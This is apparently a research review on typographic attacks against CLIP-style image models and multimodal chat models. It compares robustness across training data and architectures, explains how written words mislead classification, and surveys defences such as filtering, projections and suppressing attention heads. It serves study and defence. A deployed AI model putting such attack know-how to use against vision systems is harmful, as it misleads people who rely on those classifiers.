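| ViT-B/16 | CommonPool L, filtered with CLIP | 98.5% | 71.2% | 62.5% |
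| ViT-B/16 | CommonPool L, unfiltered | 98.0% | 88.7% | 81.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | CommonPool L, captions related to ImageNet classes | 98.4% | 91.8% | 85.1% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | Google's WebLI | 99.2% | 81.4% | 75.5% |

CommonPool is a collection of web image-caption pairs that researchers use to compare ways of filtering training data, and DataComp is a filtered subset of it. The models marked "L" were trained on about 1 billion pairs and the one marked "XL" on about 13 billion, counting repeats.

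With handwriting, the accuracy of OpenAI's ViT-L/14 falls 59 points to below the 50% expected from guessing, so the model chooses the word over the object more often than not. The accuracy of SigLIP's ViT-B/16 falls 18 points. SigLIP's training loss treats each image-caption pair separately as a match or a mismatch, whereas CLIP's scores each caption relative to the others in the batch. But Google also trained SigLIP on its own data, so the different loss may not explain the smaller drop.

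To compare CLIP and SigLIP on the same data, Westerhoff and colleagues tested four models trained on a multilingual version of LAION captions. The two SigLIP models averaged 75.8% with handwriting and the two CLIP models 69.0%, but SigLIP led by 1 point between the smaller models and by 12.5 between the larger ones. The SigLIP models probably started from image encoders that Google had already trained, in which case the comparison doesn't hold the data fixed.

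Training data affects accuracy with handwriting. Among the ViT-B/16 models that the OpenCLIP team trained in the same way on different datasets, this accuracy ranges from 68% to 92%. OpenAI's ViT-B/16 is far lower, at 39.7%.

The most informative comparison is between the unfiltered CommonPool L model and the one whose training data the DataComp project filtered with CLIP. Both have the same image encoder and processed about the same number of image-caption pairs during training, but the filtered one scored 17.6 points lower on images with handwriting. The filter kept pairs whose image and caption had a high cosine similarity according to OpenAI's ViT-L/14. Westerhoff and colleagues think the filter passes on that model's weakness to text in images. This is plausible because a caption that repeats the words in its image tends to get a high similarity score.

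However, filtering with CLIP also helps models learn faster in general. In *T-MARS* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), such a filter raised ImageNet accuracy from 17.6% to 27.3% for a pool of 128 million pairs, with the same amount of training. The filtered model could therefore be more vulnerable because it is better overall, including at reading.

### Models that may only read worse

A model that can't read will pass any test of robustness to written words, even if it is a poor classifier. One of the smallest CommonPool models chose correctly on 74.7% of SCAM's photographs with blank notes, 74.3% with handwriting and 74.0% with digital text, so the text barely changed its accuracy. Maini and colleagues report an ImageNet accuracy of only 2.5% for a model trained on an unfiltered pool of the same size.

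The next size up scored 88.1% with blank notes and 89.8% with handwriting, and the corresponding ImageNet accuracy is the 17.6% given above. Choosing between two unrelated labels is easy enough that a model can do it well while getting more than four in five ImageNet photographs wrong.

CLIP models seem to read text in images better with more training. Lin and colleagues made pictures of single words on plain backgrounds and measured the cosine similarity between each picture and its word. The average was 0.268 for a model trained on the medium-sized pool and 0.338 for one trained on the large pool, which is ten times the size. On SCAM, handwritten text did not lower the accuracy of the unfiltered model from the medium pool, but it lowered the accuracy of the one from the large pool by 9.3 points. These two models also have different image encoders, which could also explain the difference.

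In two other comparisons between models of the same design, the model with less training was more robust to handwriting, although accuracy with blank notes differed by less than a point. A ViT-g/14 trained on LAION-2B for about 12 billion pairs scored 69.3% with handwriting, and one trained for 34 billion scored 61.9%. The ViT-B/16 trained on DataComp L scored 11.7 points higher with handwriting than the one trained on DataComp XL.

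Less training can't explain why OpenAI's models do so badly. The ViT-B/16 trained on LAION-400M had about as many images and as much training as OpenAI's, but it scored 69% with handwriting in the image, while OpenAI's scored 40%. It also isn't clear that OpenAI's models read better. In Lin and colleagues' test, OpenAI's ViT-B/32 had an average cosine similarity of 0.317 with the printed words. The version trained on LAION-2B had a higher average, 0.368, but was still about 14 points more robust on SCAM.

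One explanation is that a model can recognise a word on a plain background and still give more weight to an object in the same picture. Cosines from different models are also not strictly comparable, because each model spreads its vectors out differently. A better test would measure how well every model identifies the word on each SCAM note from the full list of 206. A model that does well on this test and still classifies the image by its object is robust in a more useful sense than one that fails to recognise the word.

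The advantage of LAION's models over OpenAI's also disappears on ImageNet-Atr, where each ImageNet photograph has an easily confused class name written on it. Both ViT-B/16 models lost 37 to 38 points. Handwriting can't explain why SCAM gives a different result, because the LAION models still lead on SCAM when the text is digital. Other differences between the datasets include the number of candidate labels, the choice of words and the photographs. A ranking based on SCAM therefore may not hold for ImageNet.

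### Patch size and model size

Westerhoff and colleagues suggest that vision transformers with smaller patches are more vulnerable. They compared six models trained on LAION-2B, and ViT-B/32, which has patches of 32 by 32 pixels, was the most accurate on images with handwriting. But the four models with 14-pixel patches are also much larger than the others, so this comparison can't separate the effect of patch size from that of model size. Accuracy also varies among those four, from 61.9% to 70.9%, even though their patches are the same size.

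ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16 are about the same size, so they make a fairer comparison. The models in SCAM include both versions for six sets of training data. Two of these sets belong to MetaCLIP, Meta's attempt to reproduce OpenAI's way of selecting data. The next table gives accuracy with handwriting:

| Training data | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's | 60.8% | 39.7% | 21.1 |
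| MetaCLIP, full | 79.9% | 60.8% | 19.1 |
| MetaCLIP, 400 million pairs | 77.0% | 58.7% | 18.3 |
| DataComp XL | 79.3% | 68.4% | 10.9 |
| LAION-2B | 74.7% | 69.2% | 5.5 |
| LAION-400M | 63.5% | 68.9% | −5.4 |

The version with larger patches was more robust in five of the six cases. One likely reason is that larger patches make the model worse at reading text. SCAM's images are 512 pixels wide, so when a model shrinks them to 224, a letter 40 pixels high becomes about 17 pixels high. That is slightly more than the height of a 16-pixel patch but only about half the height of a 32-pixel patch, which may also contain parts of several other letters.

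The effect of image resolution doesn't quite fit this explanation. At a higher resolution, the same letter covers more patches and should be easier to read. OpenAI's ViT-L/14 did fall from 40.1% to 33.9% when its input grew from 224 to 336 pixels, but SigLIP's ViT-B/16 improved from 81.4% at 224 pixels to 85.7% at 512. A higher resolution also shows the object in more detail, and whether that helps more than the clearer letters hurt may depend on the model.

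Across all 99 models, Westerhoff and colleagues found no noticeable relation between the number of parameters and accuracy with handwriting. The models also differ in training data and in how long they trained, which could hide an effect of size. Among those trained on LAION-2B, accuracy showed no steady trend with size. ViT-L/14 scored 6.6 points lower than ViT-B/16, but the largest, ViT-bigG/14, scored slightly higher than ViT-B/16.

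The paper also concludes that vision transformers are more robust than ResNets, because OpenAI's four transformers averaged 43.6% with handwriting and its five ResNets averaged 35.8%. Most of this gap comes from ViT-B/32. Without it, the transformers average 37.9%, about 2 points above the ResNets.

### Training without text in the images

Comparing finished models always leaves several possible causes for any difference in their results. In *Less is More*, a team at Apple ran a more direct experiment by training the same model on different versions of one dataset. They started with 1.1 billion image-caption pairs and used text-detection software, which found writing in about 40% of the images.

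They trained one model on all the pairs, one on the 0.7 billion without detected text, and one on all the pairs with the text blurred. A fourth model learned from 0.7 billion pairs that the team picked at random, as a control for the smaller dataset. Each model trained for 340,000 steps with about 32,000 pairs in each, or roughly 11 billion pairs counting repeats. All four then chose among ImageNet's 1,000 classes:

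| Training data for ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | ImageNet-Atr | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1.1 billion pairs | 68.66% | 35.73% | 32.9 |
| Random 0.7 billion | 68.18% | 35.72% | 32.5 |
| All pairs, text blurred | 68.34% | 45.78% | 22.6 |
| 0.7 billion without detected text | 70.77% | 68.78% | 2.0 |

Leaving out the images with text removed nearly all of the drop and slightly raised clean accuracy. The random sample rules out the smaller dataset as the cause, and all the models had the same number of training steps, so written words affect this model less because of the content of its training data. The larger ViT-L/14 showed a similar pattern, losing 34.5 points after training on all the pairs and 1.7 after training on those without text. However, its clean accuracy rose by only 0.3 points, compared with 2.1 for the smaller model.

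The written words in ImageNet-Atr cover the same part of each photograph for every model, but the model trained without text loses only 2 points. Covering part of the photograph therefore probably explains little of the 30 to 40 points that other models lose.

Blurring worked much less well, possibly because the software misses some of the text. If an image contains two pieces of text and the software finds only one, filtering removes the whole image, but blurring leaves the other piece readable.

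Lin and colleagues ran a similar experiment with much smaller training sets. With 12 million image-caption pairs and a ViT-B encoder, ImageNet accuracy was 31.4% for a random sample, 37.0% for images without text and 12.9% for images that all contained text. The harm seems to come more from captions that repeat the text in the image than from the text itself. A ResNet-50 trained on 3 million images with text reached 19.3% when the captions never repeated the text, close to the 20.4% for a random sample, but only 1.2% when every word of the caption appeared in the image.

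These figures are for clean ImageNet. To measure the tendency to match words, Lin and colleagues used the same test with words on plain backgrounds, rather than accuracy on photographs with misleading text. A model they trained on 100 million pairs whose images had no detected text had an average cosine of 0.163 with the printed words, about half the 0.317 of OpenAI's model. Its ImageNet accuracy was also lower, at 52.6% compared with 63.3%, at least partly because it learned from fewer images.

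Removing images that contain text from the training data makes a model worse at tasks that require reading. Lin and colleagues trained one version of BLIP, a model that can also write captions, on 3 million image-caption pairs whose images contained no text, and another on a random sample of the same size. On a set of photographs whose captions mention the writing in them, the version trained without text found the right photograph for a caption 31.8% of the time, compared with 56.3% for the other. On COCO, where reading matters little, the version trained without text did slightly better.

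Maini and colleagues designed T-MARS to keep images that are useful despite containing text. They sorted 500 LAION pairs by hand and found that in about 21%, only the text in the image matched the caption, as on many book covers. In another 19%, both the text and the rest of the picture matched it. T-MARS covers the text with the colour of the surrounding pixels, uses an existing CLIP model to compare the covered image with the caption, and discards the half of the dataset with the lowest cosine similarities. The new model then trains on the original versions of the remaining images.

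With a pool of 64 million pairs, filtering with T-MARS raised the ImageNet accuracy of a ViT-B/32 from 20.4% to 25.8%. Maini and colleagues' main experiments did not include a typographic attack, and T-MARS may not protect against one as well as removing all the text does. It kept 250 of the 500 pairs sorted by hand, and the caption still matched the text in 54 of these (about 22%, down from 40% before filtering). The model would therefore still have many examples from which to learn to read text in images.

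In their other experiments, adding images with random, unrelated text to a small training set raised accuracy on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, about as much as adding images without text. Training on many images with unrelated text might teach a model that text is often irrelevant, but measuring that would take an attack test.

### Newer encoders and chat models

Most of the models tested in SCAM date from 2024 or earlier, and SigLIP 2 is not included. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, April 2026) evaluates 22 models, including SigLIP 2. It tests classification on ImageNet photographs with class names added digitally and on RTA-100, a set of photographs of objects with misleading physical labels. Other tests use difficult photographs without added text and computer-generated pictures of animals in unusual scenes.

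SigLIP 2 gave the best results overall, consistent with the first SigLIP's strong results on SCAM. The evaluation doesn't show whether the training data, the loss or something else is responsible. The paper presents most of its scores as charts, so it's hard to judge how large SigLIP 2's advantage is. SigLIP 2 still got about half of the images wrong in Mao, Lin and Chu's sticker test, though the text may not have caused all of those errors.

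The evaluation also covered "robust CLIP", a group of CLIP models given extra training on images containing small pixel changes designed to mislead them. These models did worse than ordinary CLIP in most of the tests and scored 31.6% on RTA-100. A written word is a large, visible change, so learning to ignore tiny changes offers no obvious protection against it. The 31.6% is not directly comparable with SCAM's two-label results for RTA-100, because Jia and colleagues describe a standard test in which the model chooses among all the categories.

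The classification tests excluded BLIP2, which connects an image encoder to a language model, because it isn't designed to choose among class names in this way. Added text had comparatively little effect on how well BLIP2 marked the area of an object, but its results on that task were poor even without text. The small drop therefore means little, as with the smallest CommonPool models, because there was not much accuracy to lose.

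Many chat models that accept pictures also use a CLIP-style image encoder, and some share its weakness. Westerhoff and colleagues gave several of them the SCAM photographs with the two labels as options (a) and (b), in random order. Three versions of LLaVA 1.6, an open chat model, use the same OpenAI encoder that scored 33.9% with handwriting when tested alone. The 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions scored about 58% and the 34-billion version scored 84.9%, so the encoder's output must still contain much information about the object. GPT-4o, from 2024, scored 96.8%, and Claude Sonnet 4, from 2025, scored 91.1%. Adding "Do not get fooled by typographic attacks." to the question made little difference. The researchers also trained a small LLaVA model with a more robust encoder, but this didn't help. Its accuracy fell by 44 points with handwriting, compared with 42 points with the original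 encoder, and it was also less accurate with blank notes.

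## How written words reach the image embedding

A written word can change CLIP's label only by changing the image embedding, so information about the letters has to get from the patches that show them into that vector. Researchers have looked for this information in single neurons, in directions within the embedding and in the image encoder's attention heads. They used different CLIP models for each, so their results don't show a word's full path through any single network.

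### Neurons that respond to a thing and its name

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* describes units in CLIP that resemble certain cells in the human brain. In 2005, neuroscientists reported that these cells each respond to one particular person in almost any form. The most famous responded to photographs and sketches of the actress Halle Berry and to her written name.

Goh and colleagues studied the neurons of a large ResNet version of CLIP by collecting the images that activated each neuron most and by generating new images, adjusting the pixels to raise its activity further. According to OpenAI, most of the neurons were easy to interpret. One responds to spiders, the written word "spider" and the comic-book character Spider-Man. Another, which the team named the finance neuron, responds to both piggy banks and "$$$".

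Such neurons offer a simple explanation for typographic attacks. A linear probe fitted to the neurons' activity gives each class *c* a score:

score(c) = b_c + Σ_n w_{c,n} · a_n

Here *a_n* is the activity of neuron *n*, *w_{c,n}* is the weight the probe learned for neuron *n* and class *c*, and *b_c* is a constant. If the finance neuron has a positive weight for "piggy bank", anything that activates the neuron raises that class's score, including dollar signs on a photograph of a dog.

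OpenAI describes this attack as forcing the finance neuron to fire, but writing dollar signs on the photograph also changes the activity of other neurons. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the dollar signs raise the finance neuron's activity by 2 and that its weight for "piggy bank" is 0.5. The neuron then adds 2 × 0.5 = 1 point to the class's score. If the score rises by 4 points in total, the other 3 come from other neurons, and the label might have changed even without the finance neuron's contribution.

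A better test of the cause would leave the dollar signs in the picture but hold the finance neuron at its value for the clean photograph. If the label went back to the dog, the neuron would be necessary for the attack. A high success rate for "$$$" isn't enough to establish that the neuron is necessary, because it includes the effects of every neuron the text activates.

Many things that CLIP recognises don't have a neuron of their own. *Multimodal Neurons* reports that CLIP represents most of the people it recognises by a combination of neurons. The team also noticed that CLIP could often recognise that a photograph was taken in San Francisco, and sometimes even identify the neighbourhood, but they found no San Francisco neuron and couldn't break the city down into simpler concepts such as "California" and "city". They suspected that the network stores this information as a direction, meaning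 a particular weighted combination of many neurons, or in some more complicated form.

### Matching photographs to pictures of words

Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022), in *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, tested whether OpenAI's ViT-B/32 CLIP model produces similar image embeddings for an object and its written name, such as a photograph of a playground and a picture of the word "playground". They printed each ImageNet class name on a white background and ran the pictures through the image encoder. They then labelled each ImageNet photograph with the word whose picture had the closest embedding, without using the text encoder.

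Using pictures of words instead of text vectors gave the correct class for 10.58% of the photographs. Ordinary zero-shot classification reached 63.36% with a set of prompt templates and 56.72% without. On Places365, a dataset of 365 kinds of scene, pictures of words reached 15.58%, compared with 39.47% for text vectors with prompt templates.

The 10.58% for ImageNet is about 100 times the rate of guessing, so the image encoder does connect written words with what they mean. But it is far below what a single shared representation should produce. Poor reading probably isn't the main reason. When Materzyńska and colleagues matched pictures of 20,000 English words to the corresponding text vectors, CLIP chose the right one 76.38% of the time. (ImageNet's class names include longer and rarer terms, which may be harder.)

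Attacks can succeed despite this low match because the word only needs to move the image embedding towards the text vector of its class, not towards photographs of the object. Suppose a photograph of a goose and a picture of the word "goose" both have a cosine of 0.3 with the text vector for "goose". If the two pictures have nothing else in common, their cosine with each other is only 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.09. CLIP's training pulls both pictures towards the same caption but never compares images with each other, so it doesn't force the two to be close.

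Materzyńska and colleagues also tested 20,000 nonsense strings of three to eight random letters. CLIP matched pictures of these strings to the right text vectors 61.77% of the time, although most of them were probably not in its training data. CLIP can therefore encode letters even when they don't form a meaningful word. A neuron that responds to both spiders and the word "spider" can't explain this, since a random string doesn't name anything.

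### A projection that removes writing

Materzyńska and colleagues then tried to separate the two kinds of information in the finished embedding. They left CLIP unchanged and trained a matrix *W* that projects each 512-number embedding to a shorter vector, keeping some directions and discarding the rest. They applied the same matrix to image and text vectors before computing cosines.

Two versions were trained on ImageNet photographs with and without added strings, half of them real words and half nonsense. Training the "forget to spell" version moves a photograph's embedding closer to that of its copy with a string added, moves both closer to the embedding of the class name, and discourages matches based on the string. Training the "learn to spell" version does roughly the reverse, moving the embedding of an image that contains a string closer to the text embedding of that string.

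A penalty keeps the matrix close to orthogonal:

R(W) = ‖I − WWᵀ‖

where *I* is the identity matrix. The penalty is zero when the rows of *W* have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. The projection can then select and rotate directions but can't stretch some of them to create distinctions that CLIP barely made. Without this penalty, the "forget to spell" version classified only 12.89% of the plain photographs correctly.

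The best results came from keeping 256 dimensions for visual content and 64 for writing. The table compares these versions with the original embedding, without prompt templates. The last three rows give the share of cases in which the model picked the right string from about 20,000:

| Task | Original embedding | "Forget to spell" | "Learn to spell" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class of a plain photograph | 56.72% | 50.37% | 0.19% |
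| Class of a photograph with a string on it | 33.04% | 40.62% | 0.13% |
| Real word on a white background | 76.27% | 1.39% | 91.89% |
| Real word on a photograph | 62.57% | 0.18% | 90.30% |
| Nonsense string on a photograph | 48.52% | 0.05% | 84.77% |

The "forget to spell" projection removes almost all of CLIP's ability to read text in images but keeps most of its ability to classify plain photographs. The "learn to spell" projection improves reading over the original CLIP, but accuracy on photographs falls close to chance. This is partly because its training also discouraged visual matches, but accuracy on plain photographs still fell to 0.99% in a version trained only to match pictures of strings to text. This suggests that words and objects mostly use different directions in the embedding, because otherwise keeping the directions useful for reading should have preserved more of CLIP's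 ability to recognise objects.

The separation also held for real photographs, although all the text in training was computer-generated. On a set of cropped photographs of words, the 64-dimensional reading projection scored 64.56% when choosing from 1,000 words, compared with 69.43% for the full embedding. The researchers also took 180 photographs of 20 objects with misleading labels attached. CLIP named the object correctly in 49.4% of them, and in 77.2% with the "forget to spell" projection.

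This is stronger causal evidence than the neurons provide, because the researchers changed the embedding and not the picture. It shows that much of the damage comes through directions that can be removed while preserving most of CLIP's object recognition. But it doesn't show that visual and written information are completely separate. Accuracy on plain photographs fell by 6.35 points, which may mean that some of the removed directions also carried visual information. The penalty also applies to each matrix separately, so it doesn't force the visual and written directions to be at right angles to each other.

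### When the word reaches the class token

A projection acts on the finished image embedding, so it can't show how information about a written word got there. Hufe and colleagues traced how this information reaches the class token in five OpenCLIP models, ranging in size from ViT-B to ViT-bigG.

Researchers trained two linear probes on the class token after every layer, using photographs from ImageNet-100-typo. One probe was trained to predict the object's class and the other to predict the written class. If a probe succeeds, the class token at that layer contains the information in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

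Accuracy for the object rises gradually through the network, while accuracy for the word stays low in the early layers, then rises sharply in the second half and exceeds 99% at the last layer in every model.

The 99% doesn't mean that CLIP reads 99% of written words, because the probes had only 100 words to distinguish, in three fonts, and could have learned to recognise the shape of each. The probes were also applied only to the class token, and the patches might contain information about the word in earlier layers, before any head copies it to the class token. Zero-shot classification doesn't use these probes, so information that a probe can extract need not affect CLIP's label.

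Hufe and colleagues also measured the probes' accuracy within each layer. A layer has an attention step and an MLP, a small network that processes each position separately. For both objects and words, accuracy rose after the attention steps and tended to fall after the MLPs, so the researchers looked for the source of the written information among the attention heads.

### Scoring the attention heads

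To find the heads involved, Hufe and colleagues measured how much of the class token's attention each head gives to patches with text. They call the result the typographic attention score. For a head *h*, it is

T_h = Σ_x [ Σ_{t in text} A_{h,t}(x) / Σ_t A_{h,t}(x) ]

where *A_{h,t}(x)* is the attention weight that the class token gives to patch *t* in image *x*. The upper sum covers only the patches with text and the lower sum covers all the patches, so the fraction is the text's share of the attention to the image. Adding up the fractions over all the images ranks the heads in the same order as averaging them would.

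For example, suppose in one image a head gives 0.5 of the class token's attention to the class token itself, 0.3 to patches with text and 0.2 to the other patches. The image contributes 0.3 / 0.5, or 0.6, to the head's score.

A few heads in the ViT-B model scored more than two standard deviations above the average, all in the second half of the network. The probes' accuracy for the written word began to rise quickly only after the layers with these heads. The relationship was similar in the larger models.

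The images for this score all had text at the bottom centre, so a head that always attends to the bottom of a picture would also score highly. The researchers have evidence against this explanation for head 5 in layer 6, the highest-scoring head in ViT-B. They compared the total attention it gave to all patches in ordinary ImageNet-100 photographs and in ImageNet-100-typo, where the text appears at random positions. If one photograph is picked from each set, the one with added text gets more attention about 89% of the time.

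The ordinary photographs fell into two groups, one with low attention to the patches and one with high attention. In the second group, Hufe and colleagues found photographs that already contained text, such as watermarks and copyright notices. The head therefore seems to detect writing in general, not just the text that the researchers added. When there is no writing, more of the head's attention goes to the class token itself. Attention weights must add up to 1, so when a head has little relevant information to copy, the remaining weight still has to go to some position, which researchers call an attention sink.

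### Shifting attention away from the text

A head may attend strongly to text without causing the wrong label. To test whether heads cause it, Hufe and colleagues first selected a set of heads, which they call a typographic circuit. They went through the heads from the highest score to the lowest, switching off each head's contribution to the class token. They added a head to the circuit if switching it off improved accuracy on photographs with misleading text. They stopped when accuracy on clean photographs had fallen by one percentage point or when switching off ten heads in a row had brought no improvement.

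The circuits contained 8 heads in ViT-B and 24 to 29 in the larger models. The paper gives these as 4.5% to 10.1% of all heads, but its totals seem to be based on 12 heads per layer in every model. The larger OpenCLIP models have 16 per layer, which would lower the highest share to about 7.6%.

The researchers then changed how the selected heads distribute their attention. They set the class token's attention to itself to a chosen value α and rescaled the patches to make up the rest:

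new weight of patch t = (1 − α) · A_t / Σ_k A_k

In the example above, setting α to 0.9 reduces the text's weight from 0.3 to 0.06 and the other patches' weight from 0.2 to 0.04. Setting α to 0 raises them to 0.6 and 0.4. Changing α changes how much information the head copies from the image, but not the ratio between the text's weight and the other patches' weight.

Hufe and colleagues varied α from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Raising α lowered the probability of the written class and weakened the attack, while lowering α strengthened it. General disruption to the network could explain a single comparison, but this steady change in both directions is much harder to explain by disruption alone.

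Chew and colleagues' correction for objects near the edge of an image is the same operation with α set to 0, applied to the last layer. Its effect on heads that respond to text could make CLIP more sensitive to written words.

Hufe and colleagues chose the circuit partly because removing its heads helped on this kind of image, so some improvement was expected. Their test of word recognition is a useful check because they did not use it to choose the heads. With the circuits switched off, the models' accuracy at naming photographed words fell by 8 to 30 percentage points. It did not fall to zero, so other heads must also carry some information about text.

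### Measuring what a head copies

An attention head could attend strongly to a patch with text but copy only its colour. Two 2026 papers from the same team therefore score heads by both where they attend and what they copy. Neither score requires photographs with class labels, although the researchers used small test sets to choose some of the cut-offs.

Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, begin with the vectors that a head can copy from each patch. They draw a random direction *u* and measure how strongly each patch's vector *v_j* points along it. If *A_j* is the attention to patch *j*, and *o* is the head's output, the patch's attribution is

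A_j · (v_j · u − o · u), where o = Σ_k A_k v_k

A patch's attribution is the rate at which the head's output along *u* rises as the patch's attention score rises. It is positive only if the patch's strength along *u* is greater than the output's. Suppose a patch has an attention weight of 0.2 and a strength of 3 along *u*, while the output has a strength of 1. The patch's attribution is 0.2 × (3 − 1), or 0.4.

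The method sets negative attributions to zero and calculates one average for the patches with text, *M_text*, and another for the rest, *M_other*. The text attribution score is

M_text / (M_text + M_other)

A score near 1 means that nearly all the attribution comes from the text. Because the score compares averages, a large block of text doesn't automatically score higher than a small one. Liu and colleagues average the score over many images and 16 random directions for each dimension, then select the heads that stand out from the others in their layer.

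They argue that some random directions will happen to line up with a concept such as writing, and that this is more likely in the small space of one head than in the whole network's. But their score averages over all the directions, so it may not depend on such luck. If the entries of *u* are random draws from a normal distribution, the average positive attribution of a patch is proportional to

A_j · ‖v_j − o‖

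This is the attention to the patch multiplied by the distance between its vector and the head's output. The method would then mainly find heads to which text patches contribute something distinctive, whether or not that information identifies a word. (The actual score averages ratios, so this is only an approximation.)

*Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* replaces the random directions with learned ones, which requires training but no class labels. For each head, the researchers use unlabelled ImageNet photographs to train a sparse dictionary, a large set of features of which only a few are active at once. They calculate a text attribution score for each feature, much as before, and a second measure called the Clarity Score.

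The Clarity Score is the average cosine similarity between the CLIP embeddings of the images that activate a feature most. A feature that responded to Siamese cats had a high score because its images were similar, while one that responded to lettering had a low score because its photographs had little else in common. Heads whose features have unusually low scores are likely to carry information about text, and this method finds them without adding text to the images.

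The two scores largely agree in the later layers. In the last fifth of each of the five models, 29 layers in total, heads with higher text attribution tended to have lower Clarity Scores in every layer. Both scores use the same dictionaries, so their agreement is not fully independent evidence.

A more direct check is to suppress one head at a time and see how much this improves accuracy on photographs with misleading text. The next table shows how closely each method's ranking of the heads matched this measured effect, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation:

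| Method | ViT-B/16 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity Score | 0.71 | 0.40 |
| Text attribution with a dictionary | 0.57 | 0.35 |
| Attribution without a dictionary | 0.65 | 0.40 |

Attribution did at least as well without a dictionary as with one, which supports Liu and colleagues' choice not to train one. The Clarity Score, the best of the three rankings on ViT-B/16, needs the dictionary. All three rankings were much less accurate on the larger model.

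*Label-Free Localization* also compares the heads that the Clarity Score selects with 20 random sets of the same size from the same layers. In all five models, suppressing the selected heads helped more than suppressing the best random set, though by only 0.2 points in the largest model. Damaging late attention heads in general therefore can't explain the improvement.

### Letters or words?

When the researchers replaced real words with scrambled characters, the heads' ranking by text attribution score stayed similar. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.98 for ViT-B/16 and 0.79 for ViT-H/14. The selected heads seem to respond to the appearance of writing, whether or not it spells anything. This fits Materzyńska and colleagues' finding that CLIP can match nonsense strings.

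A textured or blank border was a poor substitute for text in ViT-H/14. But in ViT-B/16, plain borders worked about as well as text for ranking the heads, so some heads that seem to specialise in text may respond to anything placed along an edge.

The Clarity Score became much less useful when the images had words from a list of only five written on them. Images with the same word on them have similar CLIP embeddings, so a feature that responds to text appears to respond to a consistent kind of object. Measuring the similarity of the same images with DINOv2, which learned without captions, removed the problem.

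### Agreement with Dyslexify

Like Hufe and colleagues, both papers find that a limited number of late attention heads carry much of the information behind typographic attacks. They use the same intervention, with α set to 1, and find that it weakens the attacks. But they tested the same family of OpenCLIP models, trained on LAION-2B, so the agreement doesn't establish that OpenAI's models work the same way.

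The choice of heads is less settled. *Label-Free Localization* criticises rankings based on attention alone because a head can attend to text without passing on information about it. In one of its examples, two ViT-B/16 heads attended to areas away from the text, but the attribution was concentrated on the letters. Hufe and colleagues' accuracy check should remove many heads that attend to text without affecting the label, but it can't add a head that ranks too low for the search to reach.

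Different heads may also respond to different words. In *Label-Free Localization*, one head's attribution covered the word "cauliflower" in one picture but missed "pot" in another, while a second head's covered "pot" but only part of "cauliflower". A short list of heads that works well on one set of words could therefore omit heads that matter for others.

The later papers also searched less of the network, selecting heads only from the last fifth of the layers, which partly explains why they found heads in late layers. In ViT-B, which has 12 layers, this restriction excludes layer 6 and the head that Hufe and colleagues ranked highest.

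## How several objects share one image embedding

If a picture shows a dog and a bicycle, both have to affect the same image embedding. The simplest account is that each object has its own direction and the embedding is a weighted sum of these directions, rescaled to length 1:

v = (w_1 u_1 + … + w_n u_n) / ‖w_1 u_1 + … + w_n u_n‖

Here *u_k* is a vector of length 1 for object *k*, and *w_k* is the object's weight. Suppose that the directions are all perpendicular and that the text vector for each class points exactly along its object's direction. The cosine between the picture and the label for object *j* is then

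cos(v, u_j) = w_j / √(w_1² + … + w_n²)

When an image contains a single object, its embedding has a cosine of 1 with that object's label. With two equally weighted objects, the cosine with each label is 0.71, and with six it is 0.41. Labels for absent objects stay at 0, so adding objects lowers the cosines, but all six correct labels still score above the wrong ones.

The label changes when the distractor's weight exceeds the target's. If the dog has a weight of 0.8 and the bicycle 0.6, their cosines are also 0.8 and 0.6, and CLIP labels the image "dog". If the bicycle's weight rises to 0.9 while the dog's stays at 0.8, the cosines become 0.66 for the dog and 0.75 for the bicycle, and the label changes to "bicycle".

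Several of these assumptions are false for real models. Text vectors don't point along the objects' directions, since even a matching caption usually has a cosine of only about 0.3 with its picture. Some objects also match their names better than others. If an image of only a dog has a cosine of 0.30 with "dog", and an image of only a bicycle has a cosine of 0.25 with "bicycle", the bicycle needs about 1.2 times the dog's weight for CLIP to label an image of both "bicycle".

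The directions for ImageNet's 1,000 classes can't all be perpendicular in the embedding of OpenAI's ViT-B/32, which has 512 dimensions and so can hold at most 512 perpendicular vectors. When directions overlap, a third label can score higher than the labels of both objects. Suppose a desk and a monitor have equal weights and perpendicular directions, and the vector for "desktop computer" has a cosine of 0.6 with each. The two objects' own labels then score 0.71, and "desktop computer" scores 0.85.

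Finally, the weights depend on the scene, because CLIP favours large objects and sometimes central ones, and the background contributes to the embedding too.

### Adding and swapping objects

The central claim, that the vectors for individual objects add up to the image's embedding, holds up fairly well. Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026), in *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, tested it on computer-generated scenes of two coloured animals. They estimated a vector for each coloured animal by averaging CLIP's embeddings of all the scenes that contained it. They then added two of these vectors to predict the embedding of a scene with both animals.

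The sums explained 75% of the variation between embeddings, or 84% when each animal had a separate vector for each position. A baseline labelled "Random", which seems to be an untrained network, reached 47% and 53%, so much of the fit doesn't depend on what CLIP learned. The sums fitted DINOv2's embeddings slightly better than CLIP's, which suggests that the additive pattern doesn't come from training on captions.

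The researchers also edited embeddings directly, subtracting the vector for one animal and adding the vector for the same animal in another colour. Classifiers that predict colours from embeddings were 95% accurate on the edited ones. This is better evidence than the fit alone because it shows that one object's contribution can be replaced while most of the other information stays usable.

However, these sums weight both animals equally, so they don't show how the weights change when one object is much larger than the other, as in most photographs with a small distractor.

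The text side fits the simple account less well. If text vectors pointed along the objects' directions, averaging the vectors for "large red rubber sphere" and the other objects in a scene should produce an excellent search query for that scene. *Geometry-Aware CLIP Retrieval via Local Cross-Modal Alignment and Steering* (2026) tried this on pictures of simple shapes. Recall@10, the share of relevant results that appear in the top ten, fell from 0.230 with ordinary CLIP to 0.094 with the averaged vectors. The paper attributes the fall to information lost in merging the vectors, but a difference in how pictures and texts combine objects could also contribute.

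### A proof that objects must be added

Kang, Song and colleagues (2025) argue in *Is CLIP ideal?* that CLIP's problems with complex scenes follow from its geometry and that better training can't remove them. For their proof, they assume encoders that can place every picture and text anywhere on a sphere. They consider *M* kinds of object, none a subtype of another, with one representative picture for each, where *M* is at most the number of dimensions in the embedding.

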